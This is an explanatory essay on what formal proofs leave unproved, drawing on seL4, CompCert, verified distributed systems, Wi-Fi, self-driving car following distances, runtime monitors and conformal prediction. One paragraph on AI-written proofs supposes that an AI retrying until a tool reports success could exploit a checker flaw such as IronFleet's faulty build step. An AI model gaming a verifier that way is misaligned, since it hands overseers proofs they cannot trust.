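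The trusted base is everything a software proof relies on but does not prove. It includes the specification, the proof checker, the hardware, the mathematical model of the programming language or processor, and any unverified code that passes data to the program or acts on its results. If the proof covers only source code, the trusted base also includes the compiler, which translates the source into machine instructions. A mistake in any of these can make the system faulty even though the proof is valid.

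### How seL4's developers report their proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. The research group's own account, Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, warns that formal proofs show exactly what someone has stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

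The seL4 project now lists further theorems. In some configurations the machine code provably matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Other theorems state that the kernel prevents a program without permission from changing another's data, blocking its access to resources or obtaining its confidential information. These protections hold only if the system is configured correctly, and not every theorem covers every processor.

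A separate page, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, sets out the trusted base. These are its main items:

| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | A mistake that manual review missed |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound initial state | A mistake that manual review missed |
| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | A fault, tampering, or a cosmic ray that changes memory |
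| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | A mistake in low-level code that the proof leaves out |
| No other device writes to memory and overwrites the kernel | A misbehaving device, such as a network card, or its driver |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Timing differences, which the model leaves out |

The developers acknowledge on the page that they worked out for themselves which conditions the kernel must meet for part of the argument about virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs' memory. They tell readers "you have to trust us" that the list of conditions is complete. They also acknowledge that the proof checker could be wrong, but they consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause problems.

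In more than 15 years of testing and use, the project reports no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to check whether the specification describes what they intended.

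### Secrets that leak through timing

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which is faster to read than main memory. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes how two programs that share a cache can learn about each other. If one program finds that its data has become slow to fetch, it can infer which part of memory the other has just used.

Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, used such leaks to steal data. Processors save time by executing instructions before determining whether they should run. If the instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results, but traces stay in the cache. An attacker can make the processor read a secret this way and then recover it by timing memory accesses.

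seL4's confidentiality theorem remained true, because it is about a model in which these channels do not exist. The developers had been open about this. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where they worked, already note that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". The project's list of assumptions includes the assumption that the model captures every relevant channel, and adds "We know this not to be the case." The list also shows how far the damage extends, since the functional correctness and integrity theorems do not depend on this assumption.

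Nobody could tell from the list how serious the omission would be. Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Secure Speculation*, point out that attackers can combine side channels to leak more than the channels would separately. Judging each channel tolerable by itself would therefore be the same mistake as testing the spinning satellite one loop at a time.

In July 2018, Heiser, one of seL4's creators, presented a remedy called time protection, in which the kernel prevents programs from affecting each other's speed. Proving that it works requires assumptions about what the processor's hidden state can do. Sison reports that eight years later the proof effort depends entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, and that what programmers would expect from seL4's manual is "not quite yet what's been proved".

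### A verified compiler and random programs

The seL4 developers counted their own defects, so outsiders' searches of other verified software are useful further evidence. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested eleven compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith avoids constructs to which the C standard gives no fixed meaning, so when the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program.

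One of the eleven compilers was CompCert, in which machine-checked proofs cover most of the translation. One test program compared −1 with a value that can only be 0 or 1. The code CompCert generated for PowerPC processors evaluated "less than or equal to" as false, although it is always true. This fault and five like it were in the front end, an unverified part that processes the source code first.

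Two more faults came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, and CompCert tried to put −44,432 in it, which doesn't fit. The model left out this limit because the developers relied on the next tool in the chain to reject numbers that were too large, which it did. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no faults in the verified middle end of CompCert, the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster, although tests with Csmith found middle-end faults in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could no longer find mistranslations. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end.

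This is good evidence for the middle end, which Csmith was built to test, but weaker evidence for the rest of the compiler. Csmith generated no floating-point arithmetic and hardly tested unusual ways of writing source code, so the unverified parts may contain more faults than it found.

### Three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol meant to keep the copies consistent. They read the code and tested the systems with duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and false error reports. They also checked whether a bug found in one system occurred in the others. The table also includes CompCert for comparison but leaves out its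 crashes.

| System | Specification or model | Verification tool | Unverified code or interface | Verified code failing its proved property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 2 | Not examined | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the interface faults came from wrong assumptions about networks and disks. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages by a method that can deliver the same message twice. A server that received an old update again would reapply it and could overwrite newer data. Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

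Another of Verdi's eight faults was in code that a tool had generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs.

The tool faults in IronFleet were more alarming because together they let every program pass verification, even one that asserted a falsehood. The distribution included a prover that crashed on start-up because it was packaged with incompatible libraries. The build program read only the first line of the verifier's report, which listed no errors, and missed the later line about the crash. None of the serious faults was in the core that reasons about proofs.

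IronFleet's specification was also incomplete. Its server correctly ignored duplicate requests, but the specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because the property they had proved, as they defined it, does not include ignoring duplicates. They added a comment to the code saying so. Even if their definition was right, a programmer could easily have relied on a guarantee that did not exist. Developers can find such gaps with little effort by deliberately breaking a program and checking whether its proof then fails.

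The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for mistakes in how the verified systems carried out their protocols, but found none. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 such mistakes, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. They explain the difference by saying that a single mistake can make an unverified component fail, whereas a verified one fails only if a mistake in the specification or the tools hides a programming mistake.

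### The step between the two Wi-Fi proofs

The KRACK attacks on WPA2, the Wi-Fi protocol described at the start, also relied on repeated messages. The handshake proof had established that the two sides share a secret key and that each knows who the other is. Both properties still held during the attacks, because the attackers did not need to learn the key or impersonate anyone in the handshake.

Neither the handshake proof nor the encryption proofs covered the step between them, in which a device installs the agreed key. The missing property is easy to state in hindsight: a key's nonce counter never decreases while the key is in use. Anyone who tried to prove this for a device that accepts repeated handshake messages would have failed, and the failed proof would have pointed to the attack. Tests that deliberately repeated messages, like those Fonseca and colleagues ran, might also have exposed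 it.

### The 2026 dispute over cryptographic libraries

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, whose makers advertise formal verification. Kobeissi, of the firm Symbolic Software, reports 13 vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a counter overflowed and a nonce repeated, which combines the faults behind Ariane 5 and KRACK.

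Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes the libraries' makers as answering that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Their reply, Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), also describes HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, and acknowledges several bugs in that project over nine years of use.

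By April the count had reached 16 vulnerabilities in six projects. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) sorts them into bugs in unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so a false one can let it accept a false theorem. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as verified code. If a program passed the checker only because of a false axiom or a wrong specification, its makers can reasonably call it verified and a critic can reasonably call it faulty. Neither side is neutral, since the makers are defending their product and Symbolic Software says they blocked its account and accused it of bad faith.

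The same ambiguity affects the zeros in the table above. When a program does exactly what a wrong specification asks, the fault is counted against the specification, so a low count for verified code is partly a matter of definition. This objection applies less to CompCert's middle end, because Yang and colleagues compared its output with that of other compilers instead of checking it against its own specification. On this evidence, proof removes faults from the code it covers. Knowing that the fault was elsewhere doesn't help a user whose messages fail to decrypt, but it helps a developer decide where to test. In Fonseca and colleagues' study, the specifications, auxiliary tools and connecting code typically came to only a few hundred lines, and tests aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

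Verification tools can also create a gap between the program that is proved correct and the one that users run. Hax, for example, uses 35 phases to translate programs written in Rust into a language suited to proof, and the proof is about the translation. Kobeissi (2026) argues in *Verification Facade* that some of these phases change behaviour that matters for security.

### Proofs written by AI

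A proof about the final machine code does not depend on that translation or on the compiler, but it is long and tedious to write. Until recently, even a proof about source code took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

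The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the hoped-for result of each test into a theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each of the 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorems apply only if the program is single-threaded and self-contained, and runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a version of Linux that behaves as the formal model describes.

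A library can therefore still give wrong answers, or crash when a program calls functions that the tests never reach. Andronick's talk on seL4, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, compares proofs by how strong a property they prove and how close they are to reality. Anthropic's proofs are close to reality because they cover machine code, but most prove a much weaker property than seL4's full correctness.

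The theorems also do not strictly apply to the copies of these libraries that most people run, because most laptops and phones use x86 or ARM chips, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The theorems are still good evidence about those copies, because memory errors usually originate in the source code that all versions share.

The search for proofs also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Where a bug blocked a proof, Claude patched it, and the guarantee covers only the patched version. Much as seL4's developers do, Anthropic is publishing trusted components of its proofs, along with specifications that Claude failed to prove.

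Other groups have extended this approach to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof of the whole execution of a Linux program on an x86 chip. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of Signal's software at the level of ARM machine code. Their proofs connect the protocol's guarantees to the unmodified program. Nobody had done this before for a widely used cryptographic protocol, and the lack of such a connection helped KRACK go unnoticed.

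Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to suit this work because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI tries again, so invented nonsense does no harm. This is right about the proof steps, but it makes the correctness of everything else in the trusted base more important. An AI that keeps trying until a tool reports success could also find, by chance, a flaw like the one in IronFleet's build program. Fonseca and colleagues had already noted that sound tools matter even more when the programmer is an adversary.

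*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that by September 2026 the bottleneck had moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. AlphaProof Code's agents, for example, wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that nobody needs to read, because the checker has accepted them. Those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. The specifications and model are more than twice as long as seL4's verified code, and the checker cannot detect whether anything is missing from them.

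## Safe following distance for automated cars and monitors that check the model

The makers of an automated car have to assume how the weather and other drivers will behave. Both are harder to predict than the processor in a software proof, which was designed to behave the same way every time. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of driving rules that expresses such assumptions as numbers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

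Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because testing takes too long. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat them after every software change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also accept that no car can be sure of avoiding every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that a car that follows the rules will never cause an accident, as long as other road users stay within certain limits. The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front.

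### Assumptions written as numbers

A following car obeys this rule if it keeps at least the distance

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's maximum acceleration during that time is a, its minimum braking rate afterwards is b, and the front car's maximum braking rate is B. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.

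Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². In the second before it brakes, the rear car covers 30 metres at its original speed, plus 1 metre because it may still be accelerating. It is then moving at 32 m/s and needs another 32²/8, or 128, metres to stop. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance of 30²/16, or 56.25, metres. This leaves a safe distance of 102.75 metres, or about 3.4 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

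While the gap is at least d, the rear car can drive as it likes within its limits. When the gap becomes too small, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of d, no collision can happen during this response. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so it covers the whole journey. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this proof by computer and also proved that no shorter distance is safe. They did the same for cars driving towards each other, which need 318 metres at these speeds. They left sideways movements for later work.

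Now suppose rain reduces the rear car's maximum braking to 2 m/s², while the front car, which has better tyres, can still brake at 8 m/s². The distance needed rises to about 231 metres, but the rear car's software still uses b = 4, so it reports that a gap of 103 metres is safe. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car may hit it at up to 22.6 m/s, or about 81 km/h. Gentle driving would not have revealed that the guarantee no longer applied.

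The table shows how the safe distance changes when other assumptions in the example are wrong.

| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| Front car brakes at 9.8 m/s² | 113 m |
| Both cars lose 1 m/s² of braking on a 10% downhill slope | 137 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 159 m |
| Wet road halves both cars' braking | 175 m |
| Wet road halves only the rear car's braking | 231 m |

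The rear car's own brakes matter most here. Even a designer who assumed that every car ahead could stop instantly would leave a gap of only 159 metres, which is far too short if the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s².

### What the formula leaves out

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how well RSS's numbers could describe real roads. Weast worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, which funded the research, so this was a joint review rather than outside criticism. Even so, their main finding was that allowing for every condition a car might meet can make the safe distance so long that nobody would want to use the car.

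Part of the trouble is that how hard a car can brake varies with the road and the condition of its brakes. On a downhill slope, gravity pulls the car forward and the tyres press less firmly on the road. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. If they can supply 5 m/s² in total and the bend needs 3 m/s², only 4 m/s² remains for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. Brakes also fade when they overheat, and water from a puddle can weaken them.

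The front car's maximum braking is just as hard to know. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but owners fit better brakes and tyres, and a boulder falling onto the road can stop a car faster than any brakes. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

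For two cars at 25 m/s, the calculated safe distance across 42 combinations of braking ability ranged from 1.4 metres, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind a car with very poor ones, to 727 metres, for a rear car on ice behind a car with excellent grip. Any single distance would be either dangerously short on ice or absurdly long on a dry summer road.

Koopman and colleagues also found an error in the formula. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. If the rear car in the earlier example can brake at 8 and follows a lorry that can brake at only 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car would stop well short of the lorry's stopping point. But the gap shrinks by 3 metres during the response time and by another 4.5 metres before the speeds match, so the car needs at least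 7.5 metres.

The original proof mentions in passing that the rear car's braking figure is lower than the front car's, but the lemma that gives the formula does not list this as a condition. Strauss and Mitsch later made it a condition of their computer-checked proof, which would have failed without it. Proof checking catches a missing condition like this one, though it could not have revealed the wet road.

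Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They wrote that a car could use different values on wet, icy or snowy roads, and that regulators should settle on reasonable ones. Very cautious values would prevent traffic from flowing normally, so they saw the choice as a compromise between covering more situations and being useful. This is a fair answer to the complaint that one distance cannot suit every road, but it requires the car to detect the road conditions correctly.

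To address that problem, Koopman and colleagues would divide all driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry, flat motorway or steep hills with ice. For each region, engineers would choose limits that cover its worst case, prove the car safe within them and test that case physically. The car would then estimate which region it is in from weather data, maps and its own sensors, and might switch to a cautious region before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. They admit that this can look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but it puts the uncertainty in the car's choice of region, and engineers can try to estimate how often that choice is wrong.

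### A standard for stating assumptions

Weast also chaired the working group behind IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out what safety models for automated driving must assume about other road users. The group published it in April 2022. IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022) records that Weast then stepped down as chair and that Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over.

For each traffic scenario it covers, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers must take into account about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. According to IEEE's working-group page, it does not cover errors in perception or prediction, or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Its assumptions are about other road users, whereas the dangerous assumption on the wet road was about the car's own brakes, so a developer could probably comply with the standard and still make that mistake.

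IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment to the standard, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. A companion guide from April 2025, IEEE 3321, explains how to choose and validate values for the assumptions and update them as a traffic situation develops. The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye or Intel.

RSS is also still in use. Strauss and Mitsch described it in 2023 as the basis of Mobileye's self-driving car, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) lists assigning liability and measuring safety among the applications of RSS.

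### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A car needs a runtime monitor because a written list of assumptions does not show whether they hold on the road it is driving on. The monitor is a program that checks during operation whether observed behaviour still fits the model behind the proof. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving such monitors from the proved model.

Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the level at least every ε seconds and sets the flow. The proved rule lets the tank drain at up to 1 litre per second or fill at up to (m − level)/ε, where m is the tank's capacity. If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and is measured every 2 seconds, the controller may add up to half a litre per second. At that rate, the tank is exactly full at the next measurement, and the rule then allows no further filling.

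An alarm that sounds when the level passes 10 litres would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer check something else: whether any run of the model could lead from the previous measurement to the current one. This question is too slow to answer directly during operation, because the model contains a loop, free choices by the controller and a differential equation for the water. They therefore give it to a theorem prover in advance. The prover removes the loop, solves the equation and simplifies until the only statements left are those that depend on the measurements. These statements are the monitor:

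−1 ≤ flow ≤ (m − old level)/ε

new level = old level + flow × elapsed time

0 ≤ elapsed time ≤ ε, and neither level is below zero

A computer can check this arithmetic almost instantly. Engineers could write such checks by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that it is easy to get them slightly wrong, for example by testing only the new level when the model restricts both the old and the new one.

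The monitor makes two checks in each cycle. Before a command reaches the valves, it checks that the proved rule allows the chosen flow and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one. At the next measurement, it checks that the water level changed as the model predicts. The program that chooses the flow can therefore be complicated and unverified. An older design called Simplex also switches from an unverified controller to a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs because its monitors come with proofs and check the whole model, including the physics.

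A theorem extends the model's safety proof to the real tank if the tank starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the monitor's check. Each pass means that the model has a run from one measured state to the next. These runs join into a single run from the start to the present. The proof covers every state the model can reach, so the current state is safe. The argument requires only that the model has matched this tank so far, not that it is right about tanks in general.

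That theorem covers only the present, and safety in the next cycle needs another assumption. Suppose the tank holds 9 litres and the controller chooses a flow of 0.5 litres per second, but a faulty valve lets in 0.6. By the next measurement the level would reach 10.2 litres, so the tank would overflow before the monitor detected the fault. Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which checks whether the tank could become unsafe before the next measurement if its behaviour differs from the model by up to a stated amount. If the designer allows for an error of 0.1 litres per second, this monitor rejects any chosen flow above 0.4, and the tank does not overflow despite the faulty valve.

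The designer therefore has to set a limit on how wrong the model can be, much as robust control requires an uncertainty class. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. The monitor can still detect deviations when it takes measurements, but the response is then only a best effort to reduce the danger.

### What the fallback has to do

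When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over. The switch must come early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe, starting from whatever state the system is in. For the tank, the fallback might be to close the inlet. RSS fits the same pattern, with one controller that drives normally and a simpler one that brakes as soon as the gap falls below d. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes such a design, in which the normal controller gets control back only once the gap is safe by some margin.

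Strauss and Mitsch derived a ModelPlex monitor for RSS and tested it in simulation on a rear car with a faulty controller. The car kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to respond, and it eventually crashed. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and braking at that point would have prevented the crash.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer used monitors to control a program that learns by trial and error. The program may choose only actions that the proof has shown to be safe until the observed world stops fitting the model, after which it may try any action. Their theorem guarantees that the program stays safe, even during training, if the model is accurate throughout.

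They tested the idea on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from 12,848 starting positions. The restricted learner never crashed, while an ordinary one crashed in 10,492 runs. But the guarantee covered only collisions, which a controller can easily avoid by falling behind. The restricted learner fell so far behind that it lost the car ahead in 12,375 runs, and it kept a suitable distance in only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary learner.

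In another test, the gap sometimes shrank suddenly in a way the model did not allow. The theorem no longer applied, but the restricted learner crashed from 5 starting positions, compared with 10,561 for the ordinary learner after the same amount of training. A version that also earned a reward for returning to conditions the model describes did slightly better under frequent disturbances, with 34 crashes compared with 41. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very simple simulation and are little evidence of what would happen with larger errors in the model.

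Fulton and Platzer let the learner do anything once the model fails, reasoning that a wrong model gives no good grounds for forbidding an action. This is a strange safety policy, because a model that is slightly wrong about grip still correctly rules out accelerating towards a stationary car. A fixed fallback seems the better default for small errors, though a learner might do better where the fallback itself relies on whatever has gone wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up, takes a middle course and seeks guarantees for learners that have to consider several possible models of their surroundings.

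### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can only check what the sensors measure. Suppose the tank's sensor always reads 1 litre too low. The error is the same in the old and new readings, so the change between them still matches the model, and every check passes until the tank is already overflowing. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state, but designers still have to make assumptions about how the sensors can be wrong. The same problem arises for monitors in safety cases for AI systems when the property that matters is hard to measure.

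Real measurements also never match a model exactly, because clocks drift and sensors are noisy. A monitor that required an exact match would trigger the fallback constantly, so designers have to allow some difference, and a fault smaller than that difference can go unnoticed. Proofs have a similar trade-off in their starting conditions. Platzer warns in the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* that these can be "too picky to turn on", which would leave a system that is provably safe but never runs.

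While the car cruises on the wet road, its speed and position change just as the model predicts, so a monitor detects no error. Testing the brakes occasionally, as Koopman and colleagues suggest, would help only if the test was fairly hard, because a car braking gently at 1 m/s² slows equally well whether the road allows 2 or 4 m/s². The first emergency stop would expose the error at once, since the car would slow at half the expected rate. But the fallback in RSS is to brake, and the car can no longer brake hard enough. It would have to act earlier on indirect evidence, such as rain on the windscreen, and widen the gap to 231 metres, where braking at 2 m/s² is enough.

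## Statistical guarantees that weaken by a stated amount when data change

The proof of a safe distance for a car that can brake at 4 m/s² gives no assurance about a car that can brake at only 3.9 m/s². A robust controller's guarantee covers every plant in an uncertainty class, but none outside it. Other theorems state how much of a guarantee remains when an assumption is violated by a given amount. One of them concerns conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the output of any predictive model into a range that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate.

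### Turning past errors into a range

Suppose a program predicts how long a bus journey will take. An engineer takes 19 past journeys that were not used to train the program and records how many minutes off each prediction was. These errors are the calibration scores. From smallest to largest, they are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 12.

For a 90% guarantee, the engineer multiplies 0.9 by 20, one more than the number of scores, to get 18. The 18th smallest score, 7 minutes, is the quantile. If the program predicts 30 minutes for the next journey, the prediction set runs from 23 to 37 minutes.

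The guarantee can be proved by counting. The next journey's error and the other 19 make 20 errors. If the next journey is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the errors are ranked by size. The range misses the true value only if the new error is one of the two largest, so the probability of a miss is 2/20, or 10%. In general, the set contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the engineer will accept. The guarantee holds even if the program predicts badly, but the ranges are then wider. It is an average over all journeys, so at rush hour the ranges may contain the true value less than 90% of the time.

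The method also works for multiple-choice questions, where the score is 1 minus the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer. If the quantile is 0.75, the prediction set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 25%.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Roadworks would break this assumption. If they doubled every error, the range would include only errors that used to be 3.5 minutes or less. Ten of the 19 calibration scores are that small, so coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the truth, would fall to about 53%. The program would keep printing 7 minutes either side without warning. Passengers would soon notice, but a doctor who uses a model to predict patients' health in five years might not find out until then.

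In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of changing data using two and a half years of records of electricity transferred between two Australian states. Prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 85.2% of the time, and much less often during a long stretch in the middle, when the transfers were noisier. When the researchers shuffled the same records so that their order carried no information, the figure rose to 89.9%.

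### How much coverage a change can cost

Their theorem limits the loss of coverage using total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a single observation always tells them apart. Between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53% of the time, it is 0.03. For any data whatsoever,

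coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the data and the same data with past point i and the new point swapped. The weight wᵢ is the influence of point i on the quantile. The standard method gives every point a weight of 1/(n + 1).

The proof extends the counting argument. At most 10% of the errors can be among the largest 10%. Under exchangeability, the new error is as likely to be one of them as any past error. If swapping the new point with point i changes the probability of every event by at most dᵢ, then the chances that their errors are among the largest 10% differ by at most dᵢ. Averaging over all the points gives the bound. The argument uses only the errors, so a change in the data that doesn't affect them doesn't weaken the guarantee.

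If the data points are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of point i and the new point, because a swap changes the data in two places. An average distance of 0.03 between past points and the new one lowers coverage by at most 6 percentage points, so a 90% guarantee becomes about 84%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the loss is at most the distance itself if all the past points share one distribution and only the new one differs. Coverage in this example is then at least 87%. These figures are worst cases, and coverage rises if the errors shrink over time.

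The bound can be useful even when the data as a whole are clearly not exchangeable. Suppose the outcomes are coin tosses whose chance of heads alternates between 49% and 51%. A long enough record would show that the order matters, but swapping two tosses makes little difference, so a 90% guarantee falls to 86% at worst.

The bound is much weaker for rare failures, which are usually the ones that matter for safety. The loss is added to α, so if the target miss rate is 0.1%, an average distance of 0.03 allows a miss rate of up to 6.1%, or 61 times the target. If instead no input is more than ρ times as common in the new data as in the old, and the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, the miss rate is at most ρα. With ρ = 1.4 and the same target, that is 0.14%.

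### The control engineer's version

Control theory has a similar kind of guarantee, called input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has this property if its state x always satisfies

size of x at time t ≤ β(size of x at the start, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The term β shrinks to zero over time, and γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the disturbance. Suppose x changes at the rate −x + u, where u is the disturbance. If x starts at 5 and u never exceeds 0.1 in size, then x is never larger than 5e^(−t) + 0.1. As the first term shrinks, this bound approaches 0.1, the limit on the disturbance.

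Ordinary stability does not guarantee that the effect of a disturbance stays bounded. If a nonzero x changes at the rate −x + xu, it settles to zero when u is zero but grows without limit when u stays at any value above 1. In the adaptive controllers that Rohrs and his colleagues studied, a smaller disturbance only delayed instability. The encryption proofs for WPA2 are an extreme case, because they gave no bound on how much secrecy would be lost after a single repeated nonce.

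Both kinds of graceful guarantee depend on a limit that someone has to supply. An engineer can often use physics or long records to set a limit on a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Setting one on the distance between past data and the next data point is much harder.

### The distance is rarely known

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that nobody can estimate the total-variation distance in practice, because the correct answers for the new data are not available. Past data alone cannot show how large the distance could be either, just as records of earlier bus journeys cannot rule out roadworks tomorrow. Barber and colleagues accept that their result is meaningless if the distance is very large, and that no method can guarantee coverage for data unlike anything seen before.

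This objection is correct, so nobody can learn their actual coverage from the theorem. They can still use it to work out what they need to argue for. For example, to guarantee at least 80% coverage from a 90% target with independent data, they need to argue that the average distance is at most 0.05.

One response is to give recent data more weight. Barber and colleagues reduced each point's weight by 1% for every step into the past, which raised coverage on the electricity records from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the prediction ranges about 7% wider. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step, these weights limit the loss of coverage to 2 percentage points. They help much less after a sudden change, when the bound on the loss is still 37 points a hundred steps later and takes about 300 steps to fall to 5. Weighting therefore requires assuming that the distribution drifts slowly instead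 of knowing how far it has moved. That assumption is easier to defend but can also be false.

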